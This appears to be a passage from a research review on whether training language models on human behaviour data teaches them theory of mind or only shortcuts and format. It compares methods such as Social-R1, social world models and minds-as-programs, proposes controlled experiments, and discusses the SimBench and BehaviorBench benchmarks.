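Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found a reason to distrust it. They gave the model one point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format, and trained it on different selections of Hi-ToM questions:

| Training questions | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
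|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 48% | 29% | 34% |
| First to third order | 73% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
| Fourth order only | 35% | 53% | 73% | 86% |

The trained models did best on the questions that should be hardest. The model trained only on fourth-order questions also became much worse at questions about what a single person believes, although nested beliefs are built out of such beliefs. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited regularities in the stories, which come from templates. They don't identify the regularities, but deeper questions may more often involve somebody who left early, which would make an early location the right answer more often.

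The other results support the same conclusion. Sarangi and Salam trained seven models, one on each possible combination of three puzzle collections, and tested them on OpenToM, which none had trained on. The models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% with a chain of thought. Training on FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that people join and leave, raised accuracy on two-option questions from 27% to 92%. But when the same model was asked to list which speakers knew a fact or could answer a question, its accuracy was 41%, against 43% before training. If the model had learned to work out what each speaker knows, it could have used that to make the lists. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' warning that models can get near-perfect scores on some of these tests using shortcuts alone.

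### Social-R1

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, tried to make such shortcuts harder to find. Experts wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and indirect speech, and many of the questions change what a character could have seen. People answered 89% of them correctly and OpenAI's o3 answered 59%. The researchers used 700 for training and gave the model a reward for its reasoning as well as its answer:

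$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(w_a R_{\text{answer}} + \tau\,(w_s R_{\text{stages}} + w_c R_{\text{content}})\big) \cdot R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is the reward for a correct answer, and the $w$ terms and $\tau$ are weights. For $R_{\text{stages}}$, GPT-4o judges whether the model notices social cues, interprets them, works out people's goals and chooses a response, in that order. For $R_{\text{content}}$, a smaller model trained on o3's judgments judges whether each inference fits the story. It agreed with human experts on 87.5% of a sample. $R_{\text{length}}$ is lower for repetitive reasoning and for reasoning much shorter than 400 tokens or longer than 2,500. It multiplies the other rewards, so a correct answer gets little reward if the reasoning is repetitive or far too long.

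The table shows how Qwen3-8B did on six tests from outside the training set:

| Test | Before training | Reward for answers only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Social IQA | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |

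Unlike the models in Sarangi and Salam's experiments, this one improved on several tests it had not trained on. Its average score rose by 14 percentage points, 12 of which came from rewarding answers alone. So the type of question probably mattered more than the elaborate reward, at least for this model. With Qwen3-4B, rewarding answers alone produced about 7 points of an 11-point gain and lowered scores on three of the six tests. The two papers also started from different models, so better questions may not be the only reason their results differ.

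The largest gain was on SimpleToM, where models usually go wrong by not using what they know. In the same paper, GPT-5's score on that test rises from 74% to 99% when it is reminded of the character's mental state, so a reminder can achieve about as much as the training did. Seven hundred questions are also too few to teach a model much about how people behave in shops and hospitals. The training more likely taught Qwen3-8B to consider what each character could have noticed and to apply knowledge it already had. But SimpleToM is a favourable test for this training, because its stories, like many of the training questions, depend on something a character can't see.

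Some of the gain on MotiveBench only made up for a loss from reasoning, since Qwen3-8B scored 79.3% before this training when its chain of thought was turned off. Training made no difference on Social IQA, which covers everyday situations. Still, training on a few hundred hard questions raised the model's Hi-ToM score by 16 points. OdysSim trained Qwen3-8B on 10 billion tokens of human interaction and found no improvement on a small sample of Hi-ToM.

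### Writing down who knows what

In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) get better answers without any training. A language model reads a story and, before seeing any question, writes a structured record of each step: the situation, what each person perceives and does, and what they think or feel. A model then uses both the story and the record to answer the question.

The record improved accuracy over an ordinary chain of thought in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. The average gain ranged from 11 percentage points on FANToM to 2 on Hi-ToM, where it could be due to chance. In this comparison o3 wrote all the records, so weaker models also got help from a stronger one. Such help cannot explain another result, on ParaToMi, where records by o3-mini raised o1's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.3%, even though o3-mini was slightly less accurate than o1 when answering alone.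 o1's own records helped it less.

Writing down a social situation and reasoning about it therefore seem to be partly separate skills. When o1 did both, 51 of 64 sampled wrong answers resulted from mistakes in what it wrote down and 5 from mistakes in reasoning.

The researchers also used the method in conversations, where a model drafts a remark, predicts how its partner would react and how the situation would change, and then revises the remark. On SOTOPIA-hard, a set of role-played encounters in which each side has private goals, this improved the goal score for most pairings of a speaking model with a predicting model, by up to 18%. For some pairings the score stayed about the same or fell. GPT-4.1 was much better than Llama 4 as a speaker, scoring 6.0 out of 10 against 4.5, but the two were equally useful as predictors. The partner was always GPT-4o, so these results don't show whether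 the models would predict people's reactions correctly.

### People as programs

Someone waiting at a crossing will probably go when the light turns green, and an observer can predict this without any idea of what the person believes or wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, build on this observation. They show a language model what someone has done so far and have it write many short Python programs that could produce that behaviour. Each program $\lambda$ then gets a weight based on how well it explains the record:

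$$p(\lambda \mid \text{record}) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the person saw at step $i$ and $a_i$ is what they did. A program gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to the action it predicts and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the others. Suppose there are six possible actions, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and two programs are equally likely at the start. The first predicts all four of a person's moves, and the second gets one wrong. That one mistake makes the second program 45 times less likely than the first (0.9/0.02), so the first gets 98% of the weight.

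Jha and colleagues tested this in a simple grid where players walk around and carry coloured blocks. Ten people each acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid or moving in an L-shape. After seeing 20 steps, the method predicted the next action about as accurately as people who watched the same players, and better than three other automatic methods. It did better than people on some repetitive routines, but worse when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

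Gandhi and colleagues argue that a model must reason about a speaker's mind to predict the next turn accurately. A model evidently doesn't need to do this to predict routine behaviour. The method is weak at predicting behaviour directed at a goal, which suggests that mental states are more useful there, though a better language model might also reduce this weakness by writing better programs.

Another method represents beliefs and desires explicitly. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the rules of a situation and write a formal description of it, including the goals and beliefs a person might have. An ordinary program then infers the person's goals and beliefs from their actions, on the assumption that people usually choose efficient ways to reach their goals. In one task, it uses a student's path across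 a campus to infer which food truck they prefer and where they think it is parked.

With the fairly small Gemini 2.0 Flash as its language model, this system matched people's judgments more closely than o3 did. The match was much worse when the language model drew the final conclusions itself from the same formal description. The model had serious difficulty reasoning from the description in these tasks, whereas o1's errors on ParaToMi came mainly from writing inaccurate records.

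### What each approach needs

The approaches differ most in the information they require beyond an existing model:

| Approach | Information for training | Work for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour training | Many records of what people said or chose | One prediction |
| SocialRL with outcome rewards | A score for each negotiation, and opponents to practise on | Normal use of the model |
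| SocialRL with explicit reasoning | Preferences and reactions written out by a stronger model | Reasoning at each turn |
| Social-R1 | 700 questions with labelled answers, and models to judge the reasoning | A chain of thought |
| Social World Models | None | A written record, then an answer |
| Minds as programs | None | About 20 observed steps, and many candidate programs |

Methods that add steps only at inference are the easiest to try. When they succeed, they show that a language model can do more with what it already knows, but not whether that knowledge came from pretraining or post-training. They can't supply facts about people that are missing from both the model and the case it is given.

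Training on labelled questions can teach a model to use knowledge it already has, but the labels reflect only what the labellers think is right. If experts mark the rational prediction as correct, a model trained on their labels may get worse at predicting human errors such as the curse of knowledge. A model rewarded for outcomes can score well at negotiation without being able to estimate what share of people would accept an offer.

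Records of behaviour do show how often people make each choice, so these methods are alternatives to behaviour training mainly for reasoning about particular people, and much less for forecasting populations. Of the alternatives in the table, only Jha and colleagues' method was tested against what real people did, and those people were acting out routines the researchers had given them.

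## Experiments that would separate the two positions

Most studies of behaviour training compare a model before and after that training, on people and questions much like those in the training data. If the model improves, it may have learned something about people, regained an ability that post-training had suppressed, or picked up the length and layout of the expected answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need tests that are less like the training data, and comparison models that received other kinds of training.

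### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen if each explanation alone were true. A "gain" is an improvement over the same base model given an equal amount of further training on ordinary text. The recovery column describes behaviour training applied to a post-trained model.

| | Pretraining suffices | Recovery | New ability | Style and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | Near the best possible score | Better than its post-trained version | Well short of the best possible score | Well short of the best possible score |
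| Held-out dialogue | No better at recognising the real reply | Rises to the base model's level | Better at recognising the real reply | Higher log-probability, but no better at recognising the real reply |
| Unseen populations | No gain | Rises to the base model's level | Gain | No gain if the format is new |
| Altered false-belief stories | No gain | Rises to the base model's level | Gain, if the ability is general | No gain |
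| Responses to new interventions | No gain | Rises to the base model's level | More accurate effects | More accurate rates, but not effects |
| Gain as base models grow | Zero, or falling to zero | Follows the damage from post-training | Persists | Vanishes if the prompt shows the format |

"Pretraining suffices" and "style and format" both predict that behaviour training teaches a model little about people. They differ on how well the base model already predicts people, so a study that reports only the gain from training can't distinguish them. Suppose that 70% of people accept an offer. The best possible average log-probability is then −0.61, and guessing 50/50 scores −0.69. If training doesn't change the model's score, a base score of −0.62 means that pretraining was enough, while a base score of −0.69 means that the model still can't predict how people respond to the offer.

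The prediction about false-belief stories is the least certain. Training on dialogue could teach a model a lot about how people haggle or console each other without helping it track which characters saw an object being moved. If the model didn't improve on the stories, that would be evidence against it having gained a general new ability, but not against it having gained a narrow one.

### One base model, four kinds of further training

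Several of these explanations may be partly right, so an experiment should measure how much each contributes. One design starts from a single checkpoint of a base model and continues its training in four separate ways, called arms, with the same number of tokens in each:

- more text of the kind used in pretraining
- recorded conversations between people
- the same conversations, but with each reply moved to a different conversation
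- the same conversations, but with replies written by a model

Starting from a base model rules out recovery. Researchers could measure recovery by adding a fifth run that trains the post-trained version of the same model on the human conversations.

The shuffled arm controls for style. It contains exactly the same replies as the human arm, with the same length, spelling and vocabulary, but they no longer answer what the other person said. With $x$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the reply, the best a model can learn from shuffled data is $p(y)$, while from the real conversations it can learn $p(y \mid x)$. On real dialogue, the difference between the best possible scores is

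$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(y)] = I(X;Y)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much a conversation reveals about the reply. Part of this is only the topic, since a conversation about a rash makes the word "doctor" more likely. Researchers should therefore shuffle replies among conversations on the same topic, so that what remains depends more on the speakers.

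Shuffling also does some harm, because a model that reads many replies unrelated to the conversation learns to ignore the conversation. It would then do worse on new dialogue than a second model trained on real conversations, even if the second model had learned nothing new. The experiment should therefore use tasks that no arm was trained on as its main tests, and compare every arm's score with the starting checkpoint's.

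The starting checkpoint is the best model to write the replies for the model-written arm, because its replies contain no information about people that it didn't already have. If training on them helps as much as training on human replies, the gain came from practice at the task. A stronger model would spoil the comparison, because its replies could contain information it had learned from other data.

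Held-out dialogue needs a score that ignores style. One option is to subtract the log-probability that the model gives to a reply on its own from the one it gives to the reply in context:

$$s = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

In an invented example, one possible reply to the child with the rash is "I'd better take you to the doctor", which has a log-probability of −12 in the conversation and −20 on its own, so it scores 8. Another is "OK, sure", which has −5 and −6, so it scores 1. "OK, sure" is more probable in the conversation, but the reply that fits the situation scores higher. Researchers could then count how often the real reply scores higher than replies that other people gave in similar conversations.

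### Reading the results

Suppose the starting checkpoint correctly predicts 60% of people's choices in a set of games that none of the arms contain. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Ordinary text | Human replies | Shuffled replies | Model-written replies | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | Dialogue adds nothing for this task |
| 61% | 66% | 66% | 66% | The gain is style and format |
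| 61% | 66% | 61% | 66% | Training draws out an ability the model already had |
| 61% | 66% | 61% | 62% | Human replies teach something new |

If training on dialogue doesn't improve the score, pretraining may have been enough, but only if 61% is close to the best possible score. If much higher scores are possible, dialogue may be the wrong data for predicting choices in games, and records of choices might have done better.

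Researchers should then repeat the experiment at several sizes. OLMo 2 would suit this because its training data is public and it comes in versions with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Suppose human replies beat model-written ones by 4 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 2 points at 13 billion and 0 at 32 billion. Larger base models would then have learned from pretraining what the smaller ones learned from the conversations. If the lead were instead 4, 4 and 3 points, larger-scale pretraining would be closing the gap very slowly, if at all.

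Detecting differences this small requires many test questions. At about 60% accuracy, the difference between two arms has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$ with $n$ independent questions. A 4-point lead would be three standard errors if $n$ were about 2,700. With the 192 stories about David's wine and similar objects, the standard error would be 5 points, which is larger than the lead. Giving every arm the same questions would reduce the error somewhat, but each arm also needs several runs because the order of the training data can affect the result.

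### The nearest existing experiments

Oh and Gobet come closest to this design, because they also tested models that other developers had trained for general purposes. On the 46 known experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model had a mean log-probability of −0.92. Training on people's choices raised it to −0.64, while two general-purpose models of the same size, Hermes and Nemotron, scored −0.98 and −1.43.

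But Hermes and Nemotron are poor substitutes for an arm trained on ordinary text, because post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people. Oh and Gobet also removed and shuffled information only when testing the models. A new study could easily add a shuffled training arm, in which each participant's transcript contains the key presses of someone else in the same experiment.

The dialogue study by Gandhi and colleagues has none of the three control arms.

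In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) instead changed the pretraining data, training a small model only on dialogue. It did worse than usual on most standard tests of small language models but was very good at choosing which of two replies continued a conversation. Training it on preferences between replies improved this skill further, while another form of reinforcement learning had mixed or harmful effects. These results hint that the model mostly learned a narrow skill specific to dialogue. But a small model trained on little text may generalise much less than a large one that first learns from trillions of tokens.

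### Removing social text from pretraining

Another way to test what pretraining contributes is to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then compare their theory of mind. The psychologist Michael Frank suggested this experiment, and Hu and colleagues repeat the suggestion. If models trained without these words still developed the ability, then models could learn it from descriptions of what people do; if not, explicit talk about minds would be essential.

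Linguists have used this method for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on text from which the researchers had removed every sentence with a particular construction. This removed 18.5% of all sentences for one common construction and 0.09% for a rare one. The researchers also cut the versions to the same number of lines, so that no model had the advantage of more training text.

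Descriptions of beliefs are harder to remove from training data than a grammatical construction. "She looked for her keys in the wrong drawer" describes a false belief without any words about minds. A filter that caught such sentences would remove most fiction and news, and the model would lose much more than its examples of belief. A model that has never read "thinks" may also fail a question containing "thinks" because it doesn't know the word, so a fair test would end David's story with "goes to get the wine from the" and have the model complete it.

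Some of the models needed for a rougher version of this experiment already exist. *DataDecide* (2025) released models pretrained on 25 different mixtures of text, at 14 sizes and with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. One mixture leaves out Reddit, a large source of conversation and argument between strangers. Anyone can compare the models trained with and without Reddit on new tests at little cost. But the largest models have only about a billion parameters, and Rivière and colleagues found that a model of this size still performed at chance on false-belief stories after training on 4 trillion tokens. Tests of predicting survey answers or replies might reveal differences between models this small, but false-belief stories probably wouldn't.

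Unlearning is an alternative to repeating pretraining that takes less compute. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) made an existing model forget selected data and measured what else it lost. In one set of comparisons, accuracy on Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, varied only between 44.6% and 46.3%. Social knowledge may be spread over so many kinds of text that losing one hardly matters. But a model that has become worse at predicting a document may still retain what it learned from that document, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the document was unimportant.

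### Tracing an ability and altering beliefs

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer back to the documents that made the answer more likely. The influence of a document $d$ on a test question is

$$\text{influence}(d) = L(\theta_{-d}) - L(\theta)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the model's loss on the correct answer and $L(\theta_{-d})$ is what the loss would have been without $d$. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so attribution methods estimate this difference, usually from how each document would change the weights.

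The most influential training documents for David's story might be copies of the Sally and Anne test, in which case the model probably learned the pattern of a famous puzzle. If they were novels, court reports and family anecdotes, Andreas's argument would look much stronger. The result would be less useful for deciding what to train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the special value of attribution is explanation, and that the most influential examples in a model's past aren't necessarily the best ones to show it next.

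Researchers could also alter a model's internal state before and after behaviour training and compare the effects. Steele and colleagues changed a base model's answers about Anna's cup by altering the part that selects between belief and reality. The same intervention could test whether a model uses beliefs to predict behaviour. If behaviour training taught a model to rely on what people believe, altering a belief should change its predictions of their actions more after training than before. If training taught only style, the effect should stay about the same.

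*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of a model in a simpler way. The researchers ran the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on pairs of texts, such as ones in which the model did or did not attribute a mind to something. They took the average difference between the model's internal states on the paired texts as the direction for that concept, then measured how much post-training changed the angle between the directions for theory of mind and safety. A study of behaviour training could use the same method to test whether training moves the directions for beliefs and predicted actions closer together, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Showing that the model uses one to work out the other would require an intervention.

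### Behaviour recorded after the data end

To rule out memorised answers, researchers could test the four arms on results released after the training data end, as Vivalt did for models without behaviour training. All the arms would start from the same checkpoint, so researchers would only need to limit the additional training data to the same cutoff date. They could publish each arm's predictions before a trial begins.

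Ideally, the trials would offer each group a different, unfamiliar intervention and record what people do. The researchers would then score the predicted differences between groups as well as the predicted rate in each.

### What SimBench can test

Two recent benchmarks cover part of this ground. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other multiple-choice questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a question and a description of a group, then predicts what share of the group chose each option. With $P$ for people's answers, $Q$ for the model's prediction and $U$ for equal shares, the score is

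$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance. If 70% of people choose the first of two options and a model predicts 62%, the distances are 0.08 and 0.20, so the score is 60. (To keep the scores stable, the benchmark uses each dataset's average for the denominator.)

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, which is worse than predicting equal shares. The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 15.9, and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 13.8. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but the gap between them and people is large enough that a benefit from behaviour training could be seen.

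SimBench is best suited to testing predictions about unseen populations and about scale. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Models did worse when asked about a specific group instead of the whole population, especially for groups defined by religiosity, where the score fell by 9.9 points. These groups would therefore be a good place to test whether behaviour training adds new knowledge. SimBench can't test dialogue or belief tracking, and it does not score predicted treatment effects.

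It also offers some evidence on post-training. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained models' predictions were up to 40 points better where people mostly agreed, but worse where people were most divided. They went from better to worse at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (equal shares). With two options, that is a split of about 76% to 24%. But the post-trained models stated percentages, while the researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Stating percentages works much better for post-trained models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

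SimBench has already been used to test one behaviour-trained model, Centaur. It scored 8.5, which was better than its base model but worse than the ordinary post-trained version of the same Llama model, which scored 16.6. SimBench and Centaur's training data both include choices13k, a large set of choices between gambles, so the test was not entirely outside Centaur's training distribution, although Hu, Baumann and colleagues describe it that way. A breakdown by dataset would show how much of Centaur's improvement over its base model came from kinds of questions it had never seen.

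### What BehaviorBench can test

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 tasks. Most tasks use records of economic games or answers to a personality questionnaire, and others test knowledge of behavioural science. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. To win, a model has to predict what people will choose and act on that prediction. The best models won 17% of their sessions against recorded human players, and Centaur won 4%.

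BehaviorBench scores predictions of individuals and of populations separately, which SimBench does not. Of the 20 models, Centaur came second at matching populations but 18th at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 5 came third and first. The spread of Centaur's predictions was 93% of the spread in people's answers, compared with 53–70% for the leading general-purpose models. So far, behaviour training seems to help mainly with matching the variety in people's answers.

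In some of the tasks, a model must predict a person's move in one game from what the same person did in others. A model that has learned something general about people should be able to do this. These tasks complement Psych-101, where no participant appears in more than one experiment.

Huang and colleagues also trained two models on 649,394 examples. Predictions of populations improved by 46–63%, but predictions of individuals improved by only 4–12%. These gains don't show which explanation is right. The training examples were different from the test questions but came from the same three sources, so the models could have learned the format and the typical distribution of answers. The training may also have recovered ability lost in post-training, because one of the models was Llama 3.3, which Meta released only in a post-trained version.

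Either benchmark would be much more informative as a final test for the four arms. Both are now mostly used to compare released models that differ in size, data and post-training all at once.

### Leaks, noise and cost

Leaked test items are a problem for every design that uses published material. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that critics of the early theory-of-mind results pointed to test questions and correct answers in the models' training data. SimBench's developers argue that asking models for the distribution of answers largely avoids this problem, but pollsters such as Pew publish their results as percentages, which a model could have memorised. New questions help only if they avoid familiar patterns. Zhong and colleagues found that questions about beliefs are especially easy to answer with shortcuts, more so than questions about intentions. They also identified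 four theory-of-mind datasets without such shortcuts.

Researchers can search open training data for leaks, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for OLMo 2. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the base versions of the strongest models, so they can't run any of the four arms on them or check for leaks.

Researchers also need to know the noise ceiling, the best score that the randomness in people's choices allows, but they can only estimate it. For populations, Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human answers to see how far one sample typically differs from another. On average, the best model's distance from people was 4.6 times this minimum, but the gap varied widely between tasks. When models predicted a missing answer on the personality questionnaire from all the person's other answers, the best distance was 0.34 and the minimum 0.26, which leaves little room for any training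 to help. For people's first moves in games, the best distance was 16.3 and the minimum 2.0.

The ceiling for individuals is harder to find, because it requires asking the same person the same question twice. People may remember their first answer, which makes them look more predictable than they are, or change their minds in between, which makes them look less predictable than they are. Oh and Gobet propose using behaviour-trained models to estimate the ceiling. That would be circular here, because the experiment tests whether behaviour training reaches the ceiling, though it may be reasonable for comparing psychological theories.

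The designs need very different amounts of compute. Training four arms on a billion tokens each, with three runs per arm, takes 12 billion tokens at each model size, about 0.3% of the 4 trillion or more used to pretrain an OLMo 2 model. The corpus behind OdysSim contains about 10 billion tokens of human interaction, so enough data exists.

Removing text from pretraining takes far more computing, because every version needs its own full run. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, tested how data choices affected a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Finishing every run would have been too expensive, so the runs stopped after 150 billion tokens. That is too small a model and too short a run to study false beliefs, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance. Computing grows roughly with parameters times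 tokens, so pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 360 times as much as one of Dolma's test runs. A proper comparison would need at least three such models: one trained on everything, one without the social text, and one without an equal amount of randomly chosen text.
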